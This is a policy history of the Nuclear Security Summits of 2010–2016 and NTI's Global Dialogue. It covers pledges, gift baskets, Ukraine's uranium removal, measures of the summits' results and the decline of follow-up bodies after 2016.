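# The Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Nuclear Security Summits and the Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities

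## How the Nuclear Security Summits worked and what they achieved

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a private, non-profit organisation in Washington that works to reduce the risks from nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, and Sam Nunn, a former US senator, set it up, and it opened in 2001, according to NTI's *The Legacy of Ted Turner*. From 2012, NTI ran an unofficial forum, the Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities, alongside the Nuclear Security Summits. At the four summits, held between 2010 and 2016, the leaders of about fifty countries tried to make it harder for terrorists to obtain the material for a nuclear bomb.

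### Why the material matters most

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium (HEU), which contains a far higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural uranium does, or plutonium separated from spent reactor fuel. Joan Rohlfing, in *Nuclear Security Summits*, written when she was president of NTI, compares the amount of HEU needed to a soccer ball and the amount of plutonium to a grapefruit. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, estimates that the world held about 1,240 tonnes of HEU and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025. Laura Holgate's *The Nuclear Security Summits*, a 2026 essay in the *Foreign Service Journal*, says the material is in 22 countries. Holgate led the US preparations for the summits from the White House and worked for NTI both before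 and after, so hers is an insider's account.

Making HEU or plutonium takes a large, expensive industrial plant, which is generally thought to be beyond any terrorist group. Designing a bomb is easier, because terrorists don't need the small, reliable weapon that a state wants its soldiers to be able to handle safely. They could settle for a bulky, untested device delivered by truck. As early as the 1970s, the US Office of Technology Assessment concluded that a small group without classified knowledge "could possibly design and build a crude nuclear explosive device" (quoted in William Tobey, *Descending From the Summit*, 2016). A group that cannot make the material has to steal or buy it, and governments have the best chance of stopping a plot at that step, by guarding the material properly or getting rid of it.

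No such attack has happened, and nobody can say how likely one is. But Anya Loukianova's *Improving Nuclear Security* cites sixteen confirmed cases between 1993 and 2013 of people illegally holding HEU or plutonium. Civilian sites were a particular worry. During the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union supplied dozens of countries with research reactors that ran on HEU, and many of the universities and laboratories that received them never guarded the fuel as well as a modern terrorist threat requires.

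### Who met, and how they prepared

In Prague in April 2009, President Barack Obama called for an international effort to secure all vulnerable nuclear material within four years and promised a summit to start it. When Holgate joined the National Security Council staff that August, she received "a thin file" and the job of designing the summit. Her group began by asking what outcome would justify the time of presidents and prime ministers.

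The case for inviting leaders was that specialists already knew the remedies: better guards and accounting, fewer storage sites, and reactors converted to low-enriched uranium (LEU), which cannot be used in a bomb. Holgate thought the political will to make these often hard and expensive decisions was missing. Tobey, a former US nuclear security official, adds that many projects were already waiting for final approval, held up mainly by bureaucracy. Leaders about to sit beside Obama had a reason to clear the backlog, and officials at every level below them had to learn the subject to brief their superiors. Obama's popularity abroad also helped. Gary Samore, who managed the summits during Obama's first term, described their main value as "an action forcing event", because leaders wanted to arrive with an achievement.

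Holgate's group settled on some fifty countries, which together held more than 98 percent of the world's weapons-usable material. Obama wanted a meeting small enough for real discussion, which ruled out the United Nations, with its nearly 200 members. Working outside the UN also let the organisers write their own procedures. India, Israel and Pakistan attended, although none of them belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The organisers did not invite Iran or North Korea. Many diplomats feared that the summit would compete with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and other bodies already working on the problem, and Holgate's team spent part of the preparation assuring them that it would strengthen those bodies.

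Most of the work happened months before each summit. Each leader appointed a "sherpa", a senior official who could speak for the leader abroad and get results from ministries at home, and a deputy, the "sous-sherpa". The sherpas spent many of their meetings on seating plans, speaking order and the size of delegations. As the US sous-sherpa, Holgate chaired the sessions on substance, where her counterparts drafted the joint text, identified what each country might pledge and heard briefings on the threat. The leaders had little time to negotiate. Tobey estimates that in 2010, giving every head of delegation ten minutes would have taken more than eight hours.

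The dates and numbers below come from the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Security Summit at a Glance*. The drop in 2016 is due to Russia's decision not to attend.

| Summit | Dates | Countries | Joint pledges ("gift baskets") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 12–13 April 2010 | 47 | none |
| Seoul | 26–27 March 2012 | 53 | 13 |
| The Hague | 24–25 March 2014 | 53 | 14 |
| Washington | 31 March–1 April 2016 | 52 | 21 |

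### Communiqués, house gifts and gift baskets

Every summit ended with a communiqué that all the participants had to accept, which kept the text weak. In 2010, for example, the leaders encouraged one another to use less HEU "where feasible". Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security scholar at Harvard, found "no firm new nuclear security commitments" in the final communiqué in 2016, according to the Arms Control Association's *Summit Looks Ahead Amid Concerns*.

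The organisers therefore asked each country to bring a "house gift" as well, a voluntary pledge that nobody else had to approve. Some countries promised to convert a reactor or send HEU back to its supplier; Norway promised $3.3 million for the IAEA's nuclear security work. Many of these gifts came after US embassies had spent a long time persuading governments and had offered technical help.

From 2012 groups of countries could also make a joint pledge, or "gift basket". Cann, Davenport and Parker (2016) explain in *The Nuclear Security Summit* that any participant could propose one and that the only real condition was support from other countries. In Seoul, Belgium, France, South Korea and the United States pledged to develop a denser LEU fuel so that more research reactors could stop using HEU. Thirty-one countries signed a looser basket on protecting sensitive nuclear information. Rohlfing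 argues that baskets let willing countries go further than the communiqué without waiting for reluctant ones. Critics replied that they left a patchwork of commitments, which is a serious fault when a single theft from a badly guarded site could be enough. The record supports their criticism, since by early 2016 five participants, including China and India, had not signed any baskets. Rohlfing accepts that baskets work only alongside common rules.

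Tobey argues that countries have reason to volunteer because nuclear security lacks the usual collective action problem. A country that secures its uranium alone becomes somewhat safer and loses little by going first, whereas one that cuts its carbon emissions or its arsenal alone may lose ground to its rivals.

Pledges were enforced only by the need to return to the next summit, where other participants expected to hear what had become of them. When the organisers proposed a common reporting template before the Seoul summit, countries refused it, and some objected to reporting on non-binding promises at all. Even so, 49 of the 53 countries published progress reports in 2012, and 49 did so in 2014. The reports varied widely in detail, and no outside body checked them.

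### One house gift: Ukraine's uranium

Ukraine's pledge shows the summit process at its best. On 6 April 2010, six days before the first summit, its National Security and Defence Council approved the removal of all the country's HEU, according to IPFM's *Ukraine pledged to remove all HEU by 2012* (2010). At the summit, Presidents Obama and Viktor Yanukovych announced that Ukraine would finish the removal before the 2012 summit.

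The White House's *Ukraine Highly Enriched Uranium Removal* (2012) lists the shipments. In May 2010, 56 kilograms of spent fuel left a research institute in Kyiv. Three more consignments followed in late December: 16 kilograms of fresh HEU from Kharkiv, 25 from a university in Sevastopol and 10 from Kyiv. Ukraine had promised to remove half of its stock by the end of that year, and these shipments fell slightly short. The remaining 128 kilograms left in time for the Seoul summit, bringing the total to 234. IPFM's *Ukraine removed all HEU from its territory* (2012) records that the final shipment crossed into Russia on 25 March 2012, the day before the leaders convened. Russia was to dilute the returned material into LEU.

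In return, the United States supplied replacement LEU fuel and agreed to build a neutron source, a research machine that can also produce medical isotopes, at the Kharkiv institute. Britain helped to pay for the removals. Ukraine kept a small amount of HEU for research, as the US–Ukrainian memorandum allowed. IPFM's *Small amount of HEU remained in Ukraine* (2012) puts the remainder at Kharkiv at probably tens or a few hundred grams, far too little for a bomb. Two years after the last shipment, Russia seized Crimea, including Sevastopol, where the 25 kilograms had been.

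### Results in numbers

At the end of the process, Obama said that countries had removed or secured more than 3.8 tons of HEU and plutonium, enough for over 150 weapons (Kelsey Davenport, *Obama Hails Nuclear Security Milestone*, 2016). Cann and colleagues give a lower figure of 1,500 kilograms recovered or eliminated. Their count closed in January 2016, before Japan had shipped out more than 500 kilograms from a single research facility, and Obama's figure also includes material that was secured. Even 3.8 tons is only about 0.2 percent of the world's stock, and most of the rest belongs to military programmes, which the summits largely left alone. Tonnage is a poor measure of risk, though, because a thief needs only one weak site, and removing all the material from a site ends the risk of theft there.

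The number of countries with weapons-usable material, a better measure, fell from 32 at the first summit to 22 at the last. Some accounts, including *The Nuclear Security Summits* (Kutchesfahani, Davenport and Connolly, 2018), compare the 22 with an earlier total of more than 50. That total dates from the early 1990s, so the summits can be credited with at most the last ten countries.

The summits' main legal result was the entry into force of the amended Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material (CPPNM). The 1979 convention covered civilian material in transit between countries. A 2005 amendment also required members to protect nuclear facilities and civilian material in domestic use, storage and transport. Two-thirds of the convention's members had to ratify the amendment before it could take effect, and only 34 countries had done so by March 2010. Leaders called for ratification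 at each summit and in 2012 set a target of 2014, which they missed. The United States pledged in 2010 to ratify but did not do so until July 2015. Nicaragua's ratification on 8 April 2016 brought the total to the required 102, and the amendment entered into force on 8 May.

The summits may have contributed to this. Of the 53 participants, 35 had not ratified before the first summit. By January 2016, 26 of those 35 had done so, compared with 30 of the roughly 120 other countries that had yet to ratify. However, countries with nuclear industries had more reason both to attend and to ratify. The treaty's requirements are also modest. It obliges governments to have rules for protecting material but does not specify how strict those rules must be or provide for inspections.

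Funding for the IAEA's nuclear security work also grew. Kutchesfahani and colleagues show that voluntary contributions rose from €18 million in 2011 to €47.5 million in 2016, while the amount from the agency's regular budget rose only from €4.1 million to €5.4 million. By 2016, the work depended on donations that governments could stop at any time.

The record on peer reviews is more mixed than the summits' admirers suggest. For these reviews, the IAEA sends foreign experts to examine a country's security laws and sites at that country's request. Figures from the same source imply 48 missions in the fourteen years to 2009 and 27 in the seven years from 2010, a rise from about 3.4 a year to 3.9. The mix of countries requesting reviews changed more. China, France, Japan, Britain and the United States all requested them, and an Asian official told Davenport that a service once meant for "states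 with security concerns" had become accepted good practice.

### What the totals of pledges count

Published counts of what countries promised or did range from roughly 350 to 935. The White House's *The Nuclear Security Summits* gives over 260 national commitments from the first three summits, more than three-quarters of them carried out, and nearly 90 more from 2016. Holgate gives 935, as do Kutchesfahani and colleagues, who profiled each country, mainly from its own progress reports, and listed the steps it had announced, begun or finished. They found between 8 and 30 per country. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation called the 935 "actions" when it announced their study. The White House total is therefore best read as a count of promises made at the summits, and the 935 as a count of separate steps that outside researchers found in governments' own accounts. The three-quarters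 completion rate should not be applied to the larger number.

Pledge counts vary even for a single summit. The Arms Control Association (2012) listed 67 pledges from the 2010 summit and judged about 80 percent complete by February 2012, stating that its assessment was limited to public documents. In a later report from the same association, Cann and colleagues counted 60 pledges and judged more than 90 percent complete.

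Even a more careful count would not show how much the pledges mattered. Governments chose their own promises and largely reported on their own performance, so a high completion rate may partly reflect easy promises. The items also differ greatly in importance. Algeria's new master's course in nuclear security and Japan's removal of half a tonne of bomb material each take up one line in the respective country's profile.

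It is even harder to know what would have happened without the summits. The US programme to remove HEU from other countries began in 2004, and sixteen countries had cleared out their stocks between 1992 and 2009, before any summit met. Of the fourteen countries that Kutchesfahani and colleagues list as becoming free of HEU between 2010 and 2017, five never attended a summit. Conversions of reactors to LEU slowed from 18 in the five years before 2009 to 9 in the five years after, partly because the remaining reactors were technically harder to convert. The Arms Control Association's list of accomplishments for the 2014 summit includes a US–Russian deal to dilute 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium, which had been running for well over a decade. However, the number of countries giving up their material rose from about one a year before the summits to between one and two a year during them,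 and deliveries such as Ukraine's clustered close to the summit dates. Both sets of facts fit Tobey's explanation that the summits worked mostly by pushing through projects that officials had already planned but could not get approved.

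## The Global Dialogue and four proposals it took to the summits

The summits were better at pushing through old projects than at producing new ones, and the sherpas had little time for ideas that might fail. In July 2012, four months after the Seoul summit, NTI opened the Global Dialogue so that officials could try out such ideas before taking them into the formal talks. NTI's own history of the project, *Fostering Nuclear Security Leadership and Innovation* (2023), is the fullest account of what followed.

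### How the meetings worked

The Dialogue brought serving officials and people outside government together to talk without negotiating. Diplomats call this format Track 1.5 because it falls between official negotiation (Track 1) and talks among private experts (Track 2). According to NTI's *1st Global Dialogue Rapporteur's Report*, participants could use what they heard but could not attribute it to a person or a government.

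The meetings were small, with 35 people at the first, 31 at the second and 41 at the third. Many participants were also preparing the summits, so they could take ideas from the meetings straight into that work. The participants named in NTI's *Third Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities* (2013) include the sherpas of Australia and Egypt, US sous-sherpa Holgate, and members of the Dutch team organising the 2014 summit. Diplomats from Russia, India and Pakistan also attended, as did managers from nuclear companies such as Canada's Bruce Power.

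NTI sent out discussion papers in advance. A speaker opened each session, and after the general debate participants split into smaller groups to draft proposals, which they brought back to the full meeting. According to NTI's *2nd Global Dialogue on Nuclear Security Priorities* (2012), the organisers then condensed the results into four "non-papers", short texts without NTI branding, and urged officials to share the proposals with colleagues. Leaving off the branding made it easier for governments to adopt the ideas, but it also makes it harder to trace where a government got them.

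NTI held three meetings before the 2014 summit in The Hague. It then began a second series in Prague to prepare for the 2016 summit, according to NTI's *September 2014 Global Dialogue*.

| Place | Date | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Warrenton, Virginia | 23–25 July 2012 | Gaps in the existing system; NTI's five features |
| Dalfsen, Netherlands | 9–11 October 2012 | Best practices, assurances, military material |
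| Annecy, France | 28–30 May 2013 | Assurances, the role of industry, what should follow the summits |
| Prague | 17–20 September 2014 | Military material |
| New York | May 2015 | Plutonium, military material |
| San Francisco | January 2016 | The Contact Group |

The Canadian government, the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation paid for the Dialogue over its first ten years.

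### Five features and a country ranking

In NTI's *Non-Paper 1*, the organisation called the existing rules "a patchwork". Its argument was that terrorists will steal material wherever security is lax and may use it somewhere else, so every country has an interest in how well the others guard theirs. At Warrenton, NTI proposed five features of a stronger global system:

- It covers all nuclear material, and all facilities that might hold it, at all times.
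- Countries apply best practices consistently.
- Each country has internal checks that hold people accountable for security.
- Each country can assure others that its material and facilities are secure.
- Countries reduce their stocks of weapons-usable material and the number of sites that hold it, or eliminate them where they can.

At Dalfsen, participants wanted international standards added to best practices, and NTI changed the list. NTI decided against pursuing a new treaty. In a paper for the same meeting, it argued that governments did not agree that one was needed, and that waiting for agreement would delay improvements they could make voluntarily.

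In 2012 NTI also published the first edition of its Nuclear Security Index, which ranks countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. Officials could speak freely in the Dialogue because nobody would quote them, whereas the Index made their countries' scores public. NTI says the Index gave participants benchmarks and a push to act, but in its written history it does not name a government that changed a policy because of its rank. The trade publication Exchange Monitor covered the rankings, reporting in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 20 No. 2* that Finland had come first of 45 countries for protection against sabotage.

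### Highly enriched uranium in civilian use

Reducing civilian use of HEU was summit policy before the Dialogue existed. Leaders encouraged it in the White House's *Communiqué of the Washington Nuclear Security Summit* (2010), and in the Nuclear Security Summit's *Seoul Communiqué* (2012) they asked willing countries to announce specific steps by the end of 2013.

Between 2014 and 2016, participants used the Dialogue to work out joint pledges for the final summit. Norway, whose officials took part, sponsored a gift basket on minimising and eliminating civilian HEU, and 20 other countries joined it at the 2016 summit. In January 2017 Norway sent the text to the IAEA, which issued it as Information Circular 912 and so circulated it to countries that had never attended a summit. NTI describes the basket as a result of the Dialogue. The Dialogue may well have helped to shape the pledge and find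 supporters for it, but the pledge's aim predated the Dialogue.

### Plutonium

The leaders were slower to address plutonium stocks. In 2010 and 2012 they agreed only that countries should secure, account for and consolidate the material. The Nuclear Security Summit (2014) in The Hague also encouraged countries to keep their stocks of separated plutonium "to the minimum level", consistent with national requirements.

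In 2015 Dialogue participants discussed near-term steps to reduce these stocks and agreed to support a gift basket. The proposal stalled in the formal negotiations and never reached the summit agenda. NTI does not say which governments objected, or why. One likely reason is that countries that separate plutonium from spent fuel mostly do so to use it as fuel, so a promise to hold less of it would have affected their energy policy, whereas a reactor operator can replace HEU with LEU and keep the reactor running.

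### Military material

More than 80 percent of the world's weapons-usable material is outside civilian programmes, and neither the IAEA's security guidelines nor the CPPNM covers it. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, applies to all stocks, but the specialists Ratz and Roth point out that its requirements are vague.

At Dalfsen, the physicist Pavel Podvig broke down the total. Active warheads held 13 percent of the material, retired warheads 10 percent and naval fuel programmes 7 percent. Governments had declared another 11 percent surplus to defence needs. The largest share, 43 percent, was a mixture of bulk storage, weapon components and research material. Corey Hinderstein, then an NTI vice president, concluded that about three-quarters of the non-civilian material was not in weapons and could in principle be included in ordinary security discussions. She also questioned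 whether military custody was as safe as people assumed, and reminded the meeting that six US nuclear weapons had once been flown across the country and that no one had noticed for more than 36 hours.

Some participants thought that raising the subject could wreck the summits by turning them into an argument about weapons stockpiles. Others replied that a few nuclear-armed countries could offer a gift basket of their own, which would keep the matter out of the main negotiation. Participants still disagreed at Annecy, where one warned that pressing the issue might damage the limited cooperation between nuclear-armed countries.

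NTI then set up a study group with members from China, France, Pakistan, Russia, Britain and the United States (Browne, Lugar and Nunn, *Bridging the Military Nuclear Materials Gap*, 2015). In 2015, Dialogue participants considered the group's draft recommendations and generally liked the idea of a "tailored" basket of confidence-building measures, with each country choosing its own. In a paper for the Dialogue, NTI asked countries to guard military material at least as well as comparable civilian material.

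No gift basket emerged in 2016. In the final communiqué, leaders accepted a responsibility to secure all nuclear material, "including nuclear materials used in nuclear weapons". Leaders had agreed to almost the same words in 2010, two years before the Dialogue began, and Hinderstein had quoted them at Dalfsen, though NTI presents the 2016 sentence as notable. Only the phrase "at all times", which leaders added to the sentence in 2014, may reflect NTI's influence, since it is also in NTI's first feature.

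NTI regards the omission as a serious gap, and others outside the organisation agreed. Davenport called military stockpiles "the elephant in the room" in The Intercept's *Obama's Nuclear Security Summit Overlooks 98 Percent of the World's Bomb-Ready Uranium* (2016). The argument for leaving weapons out was that it kept the talks practical. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the White House coordinator for the issue, explained in March 2014 that the United States had kept disarmament off the agenda so that countries with nuclear programmes would take part fully, according to the transcript of NTI's *Future of Global Nuclear Security Policy Summit*. The worry had some basis, as Amandeep Gill, an Indian diplomat who had been at Annecy, recounts in *The 2014 Nuclear Security Summit at The Hague* (2020) that some countries used a gift basket there to push for disarmament.

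Sherwood-Randall said that future summits needed to address the security of military material. The aim of keeping the talks practical explains the thin communiqué well, since that needed everyone's consent, but it poorly explains the missing gift basket, which needed only a few willing countries. The nuclear-armed states were the obstacle. Russia, with one of the two largest military stocks, did not attend in 2016. The United States acted alone, and the Nuclear Security Summit (2016) website carried its fact sheet on how it protects its military material.

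### The Contact Group

At Annecy in 2013, participants discussed what should follow the summits. John Carlson, an adviser to NTI, presented eight options, including further summits, regular meetings of ministers, and a process under the IAEA. He wanted to keep leaders involved without tiring them out, and to bring in more countries without giving any of them the power to obstruct. Participants did not agree on a model, or on whether leaders should meet again in 2016. Several complained that the group was debating the form of a successor before deciding its purpose. Most thought that simply handing the summits' work to the IAEA was neither feasible nor desirable in the near term.

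After the United States announced that the 2016 summit would be the last, Dialogue participants suggested that a small "core group" of countries continue the work. By the San Francisco meeting in January 2016, the proposal had become a "contact group" that would track whether countries kept their promises, hold them to account and give them occasions to make new ones. On 1 April, leaders pledged in a joint statement to set up a high-level group to carry on the work (World Nuclear News, *Leaders pledge to build on security summit series*, 2016). That October, Canada sent the principles of the Nuclear Security Contact Group to the IAEA, which issued them as Information Circular 899.

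### Why two proposals succeeded

The HEU basket and the Contact Group could both go ahead without the most reluctant governments. A country that had already given up HEU, or planned to, could sign Norway's text without giving up much more, and a country that wanted to keep using HEU could stay out without making the pledge worthless. The Contact Group mainly required officials to keep meeting. A plutonium basket would have meant little without the handful of countries that separate plutonium, and a basket on military material would have been meaningless without nuclear-armed states, but these countries had the most to lose by signing.

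The successful proposals also had government backing. Norway sponsored the HEU basket, and Canada, which helped pay for the Dialogue, took the Contact Group's principles to the IAEA. NTI names no sponsor for the other two. With only four cases, it is hard to tell whether those proposals failed for lack of a sponsor or governments declined to sponsor them because they expected them to fail.

### How much credit NTI can claim

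According to NTI's history, the first three Dialogue meetings built a consensus on the principles of a stronger system, and the 2014 communiqué reflected this when leaders recognised the need for a "strengthened and comprehensive international nuclear security architecture". Readers can check this claim against the summit texts. The Dialogue began after the 2012 Seoul summit, so only changes made in 2014 or later could be due to it.

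| Subject | Washington, 2010 | Seoul, 2012 | The Hague, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security "architecture" | Leaders call treaties essential parts of it | It heads a section | Leaders want it "strengthened and comprehensive" |
| Material in weapons | States must secure it | The same | States must secure it "at all times" |
| Separated plutonium | Secure and consolidate | The same | Also keep stocks to a minimum |
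| Voluntary steps to show others that security works | No list | No list | A list of measures |

The claim about "architecture" is weak. Leaders had used the term since 2010 and only added two adjectives to it in 2014. NTI's footnote for the quotation cites its own record of the Annecy meeting, which NTI finished nine months before the summit. NTI was more careful in 2014, when it wrote only that the results of the summit were "consistent with" its principles.

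Other organisations were making similar arguments. In July 2013, the Arms Control Association and a partner group published *2014 Nuclear Security Summit Must Focus On Building an International Nuclear Security Governance System* (2013), which urged governments to build an international system for nuclear security. The Asan Institute's *Building International Confidence and Responsibility in Nuclear Security* (2013), published a month earlier as part of a separate project, recommended ways for countries to build confidence in one another's nuclear security.

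The list of voluntary measures is much better evidence, because it closely matches what NTI called "international assurances", meaning voluntary steps that give others confidence in a country's security without revealing sensitive details. Holgate's example was the Netherlands, which announced that IAEA experts had reviewed its security and published some of their findings. NTI presented seven kinds of assurance at the Dalfsen meeting in October 2012. The idea went to the sherpas in Istanbul in November, and by April 2013 the sous-sherpas were discussing how to carry it out. Robert Floyd, the Australian sherpa, told the Annecy meeting that governments broadly liked the idea but worried about sovereignty, secrecy and extra bureaucracy. Some also disliked the word "assurances" and preferred to talk about building confidence.

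The 2014 communiqué appears to reflect that discussion. Leaders listed measures that countries could take to show that their security was effective "while protecting sensitive information". The communiqué does not use the word "assurances", but it includes four of NTI's seven proposals in some form: sharing information, inviting peer reviews, exchanging good practices and certifying staff. It omits NTI's suggestions of a "trusted agent" and of bilateral programmes. Less than two weeks before the summit, Sherwood-Randall, a senior official, clearly credited NTI, saying that the concept "has been innovated by the work of NTI", although she was speaking at an event that NTI co-sponsored.

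It is unclear how much the measures improved security. One participant at Annecy observed that assurances would not have prevented recent US lapses such as the 2012 break-in at the Y-12 weapons plant in Tennessee.

Gill credits the Dutch, working with the United States, with the advances of 2014. This is compatible with NTI's account, since Dutch and American officials attended the Dialogue and could take ideas from it into the negotiations. They also had other sources. The Stanley Center, a US policy organisation, says a joint report by outside groups reached the sherpas at their meeting in Vilnius in June 2015.

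The main evidence for the origins of the Contact Group is still NTI's own account. The Annecy record confirms that participants were looking for a successor to the summits in 2013, and World Nuclear News confirms what leaders announced in 2016, but neither shows that the "core group" idea began in the Dialogue rather than among the sherpas.

People also moved between NTI and the US summit team. Holgate worked for NTI before and after her time at the White House, and Hinderstein also worked for both. At the Annecy meeting, which was run by NTI, then her former employer, Holgate explained why the US government had adopted assurances as official policy. These moves gave NTI a channel that most private organisations lack, and they probably helped its ideas to spread. They also mean that American officials who praised NTI were partly praising their own colleagues' work. Some of the outside experts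 were close to the project too. Tobey led a session at Dalfsen, and both he and Bunn took part at Annecy.

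## Why the summits ended and what continued after 2016

At the April 2016 summit in Washington, leaders declared that the summit process was ending "in this format" (White House, *Nuclear Security Summit 2016 Communiqué*, 2016). Obama had less than a year left in office. Kile's *International cooperation to enhance nuclear security* reports that the organisers had always presented the summits as a way to strengthen existing international bodies, and that Obama called the 2016 meeting a "transition summit".

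Enthusiasm was also running low. Leaders rarely meet four times on one narrow technical subject, and Tobey describes a growing "summit fatigue". Werner Bauwens, the Belgian sherpa, had prepared four summits for four different Belgian leaders and compared the mood to tourism: "I have seen it. I have done it." The easier work was mostly finished, because leaders had preferred pledges that brought quick results. NTI's Index found no improvement between 2014 and 2016 in core measures such as guarding sites and accounting for material. Weeks before the last summit, Obama proposed cutting US funding for nuclear security cooperation by 24 percent, which the administration attributed to completed projects and the end of its work in Russia. Progress had therefore slowed before the summits stopped, so their end cannot explain all of the later decline.

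### Russia's boycott

*Russia Skips Summit Planning Meeting* (Reif and Horner, 2014) reports that Russia missed a late October 2014 planning session for the final summit. On 5 November, its Foreign Ministry announced that Russia would not take part in the preparations. A diplomat familiar with Moscow's position told The Moscow Times (2014) that Russia already had reservations at the Hague summit that March and that tensions with the United States over Ukraine had added to them. Samore, who had left the White House by then, said in the same article that nuclear security had become "a victim of geopolitics".

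Russia officially objected to how the organisers wanted to hand the summits' work to international bodies with much wider memberships. Groups of summit countries would draft the plans for these bodies, which Russia's foreign ministry called "external interference" in a statement carried by TASS. Putin later complained that the organisers had invited Russia to help draft only one of the five plans, according to the Arms Control Association. By January 2016 the ministry was also arguing that the summits' political agenda was "exhausted" and that no pending decision needed leaders' involvement, Interfax (2016) reported.

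The procedural complaint may have been partly a pretext, since Russia ended most nuclear security cooperation with the United States around the same time. The plans were also voluntary and applied only to the countries that adopted them. But most members of the UN and the IAEA had no say in them.

### The five action plans

The plans contained 137 commitments. Brookings' *Takeaways from Obama's last Nuclear Security Summit* summarises what leaders wanted from each body:

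- **IAEA:** hold ministerial meetings on nuclear security and take a stronger lead in coordinating the work of others.
- **United Nations:** help countries to carry out Resolution 1540 and the convention against nuclear terrorism.
- **Interpol:** improve the sharing of information about nuclear smugglers.
- **Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism:** run more exercises and training. The United States and Russia led this voluntary partnership together.
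- **Global Partnership Against the Spread of Weapons and Materials of Mass Destruction:** match countries that needed help with donors.

Bunn found "few steps beyond what those institutions are already doing". Trevor Findlay, another Harvard specialist, called the IAEA plan "more wish list than action plan" because it gave the agency no new powers or money.

Their doubts proved justified. In *Sustaining Attention on the Security of Nuclear Materials and Facilities*, Holgate (2025) concludes that the plans proved less durable than their drafters had hoped, and describes problems at four of the five bodies. The Global Initiative suspended its work because the United States and Russia could no longer lead it together. The Global Partnership turned to chemical and biological threats. Disputes among the permanent members of the Security Council hampered the committee of experts that supports Resolution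 1540. The IAEA's nuclear security fund was losing donors, and the agency carried out three peer-review missions in 2024, down from five or six a year before the pandemic. One former summit host, which Holgate does not name, has said its focus on nuclear security is over.

The gift baskets that countries had turned into IAEA circulars have done little better. According to Holgate, only the one on insider threats, meaning theft or sabotage by a site's own staff, had gained new signatories in the previous five years. In *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World*, Samantha Neakrase (2026), a senior director at NTI, is more positive about the countries that had already signed. She writes that Belgium and the United States still lead work on insider threats, Britain on transport and Norway on HEU. But she counts only two countries that have given up their weapons-usable material since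 2016, while she credits the summits with fifteen.

### The Contact Group

The Contact Group first met in Vienna on 23 September 2016. The Arms Control Association counted 29 founding countries in May 2016, while Tobey and Kile give 40. Any country could join, including those that had never attended a summit, and senior officials were to meet every year alongside the IAEA's General Conference.

The group met regularly until the pandemic, but it was already struggling. In a December 2019 speech (Ford 2019, in *Nuclear Security*), US Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Ford admitted that progress had been "slower than we had hoped" and that members could assume attendance was enough to prove their commitment. He believed the group had helped secure gradual increases in the IAEA's regular budget for nuclear security. As another gain, he cited a 2018 General Conference resolution in which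 countries agreed that good security improves how people see peaceful nuclear activities.

Neakrase writes that the group had trouble keeping senior officials involved and became dormant during the pandemic. By June 2025 Holgate had called it "moribund". COVID-19 stopped the meetings, but Ford's complaints suggest that the group had lost much of its purpose before then. The group, one of the two Dialogue proposals that succeeded in 2016, lasted about four years in practice.

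### Ministerial conferences and the treaty review

After national leaders stopped meeting, the main meetings were the IAEA's ministerial conferences and the reviews of the amended CPPNM. Summit countries had wanted a ministerial conference every three years, but the gap has grown to about four.

| Date | Meeting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | IAEA conference | Weak declaration |
| February 2020 | IAEA conference | Fuller declaration |
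| March–April 2022 | Treaty review | Outcome document agreed by consensus |
| May 2024 | IAEA conference | No declaration |
| 5–9 April 2027 | Treaty review | Planned |
| 2028 | IAEA conference | Planned |

At the first conference after the summits, countries that had not attended the summits refused to build on their conclusions, which showed how hard it would be to extend the summits' work, according to *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*, a 2018 article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. The ministers also left out substantive language that they had agreed on in 2013, before the handover began. Diplomats told the article's author that summit countries had since become wary of even mentioning the summits in IAEA proposals.

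Ministers restored that language in 2020 and added that good security can increase public confidence in nuclear technology. In 2024 fewer ministers came, and for the first time governments failed to agree on a declaration. Holgate blames countries that have long challenged the IAEA's role in nuclear security, again without naming them. More than 70 countries still supported a separate statement by the conference's co-presidents, and at least 25 supported each of two joint statements on nuclear energy and security, which followed the gift-basket method.

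The treaty review went much better, although it opened a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The parties agreed on a detailed outcome document, in which they "welcomed the contribution of non-governmental organizations" to persuading more countries to join. NTI says this was the first time governments had recognised such organisations in a negotiated consensus document on nuclear security. More than a dozen of these organisations were invited, and some addressed the delegates.

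One advantage was that the treaty required the meeting. The amendment provides for a review five years after its entry into force, which meant 2021, and the pandemic delayed it by a year. The parties had also been preparing since late 2018, according to the timeline in *A Roadmap to the 2027 A/CPPNM Review Conference* (Neakrase, 2025). Later reviews take place only if a majority of the parties asks for one. In 2022 a majority requested another within six years, and the IAEA plans to hold it on 5–9 April 2027. Neakrase wants the parties to make reviews permanent, with each conference setting the date of the next.

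### Were the summits badly designed?

CSIS traces some of these difficulties to the design of the summits, beginning with their dependence on Obama. Leaders who had shown little interest in nuclear security before brought pledges because they wanted to be photographed with a popular president. Tobey largely agrees. He cites Pew surveys in 24 countries, where confidence in the US president rose by an average of more than 38 points between 2008 and 2009. He also concedes that Obama's appeal had become "a liability in the end", especially with Putin. In the organisers' defence, Holgate points out that many of the results were irreversible, since a country that has shipped out its uranium does not get it back when a president leaves office. Dependence on one leader did more damage to work that needed money and attention every year.

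The summits' close association with Washington also meant that a dispute with the United States could turn a country against them, as happened with Russia. CSIS recommended sharing the leadership and cited the Global Initiative, which had American and Russian co-chairs, as a model. The Initiative's later suspension weakens that advice, because it showed that shared leadership was just as vulnerable to the same dispute. The United States had offered Russia the chance to host the second summit, but Russia did not host it.

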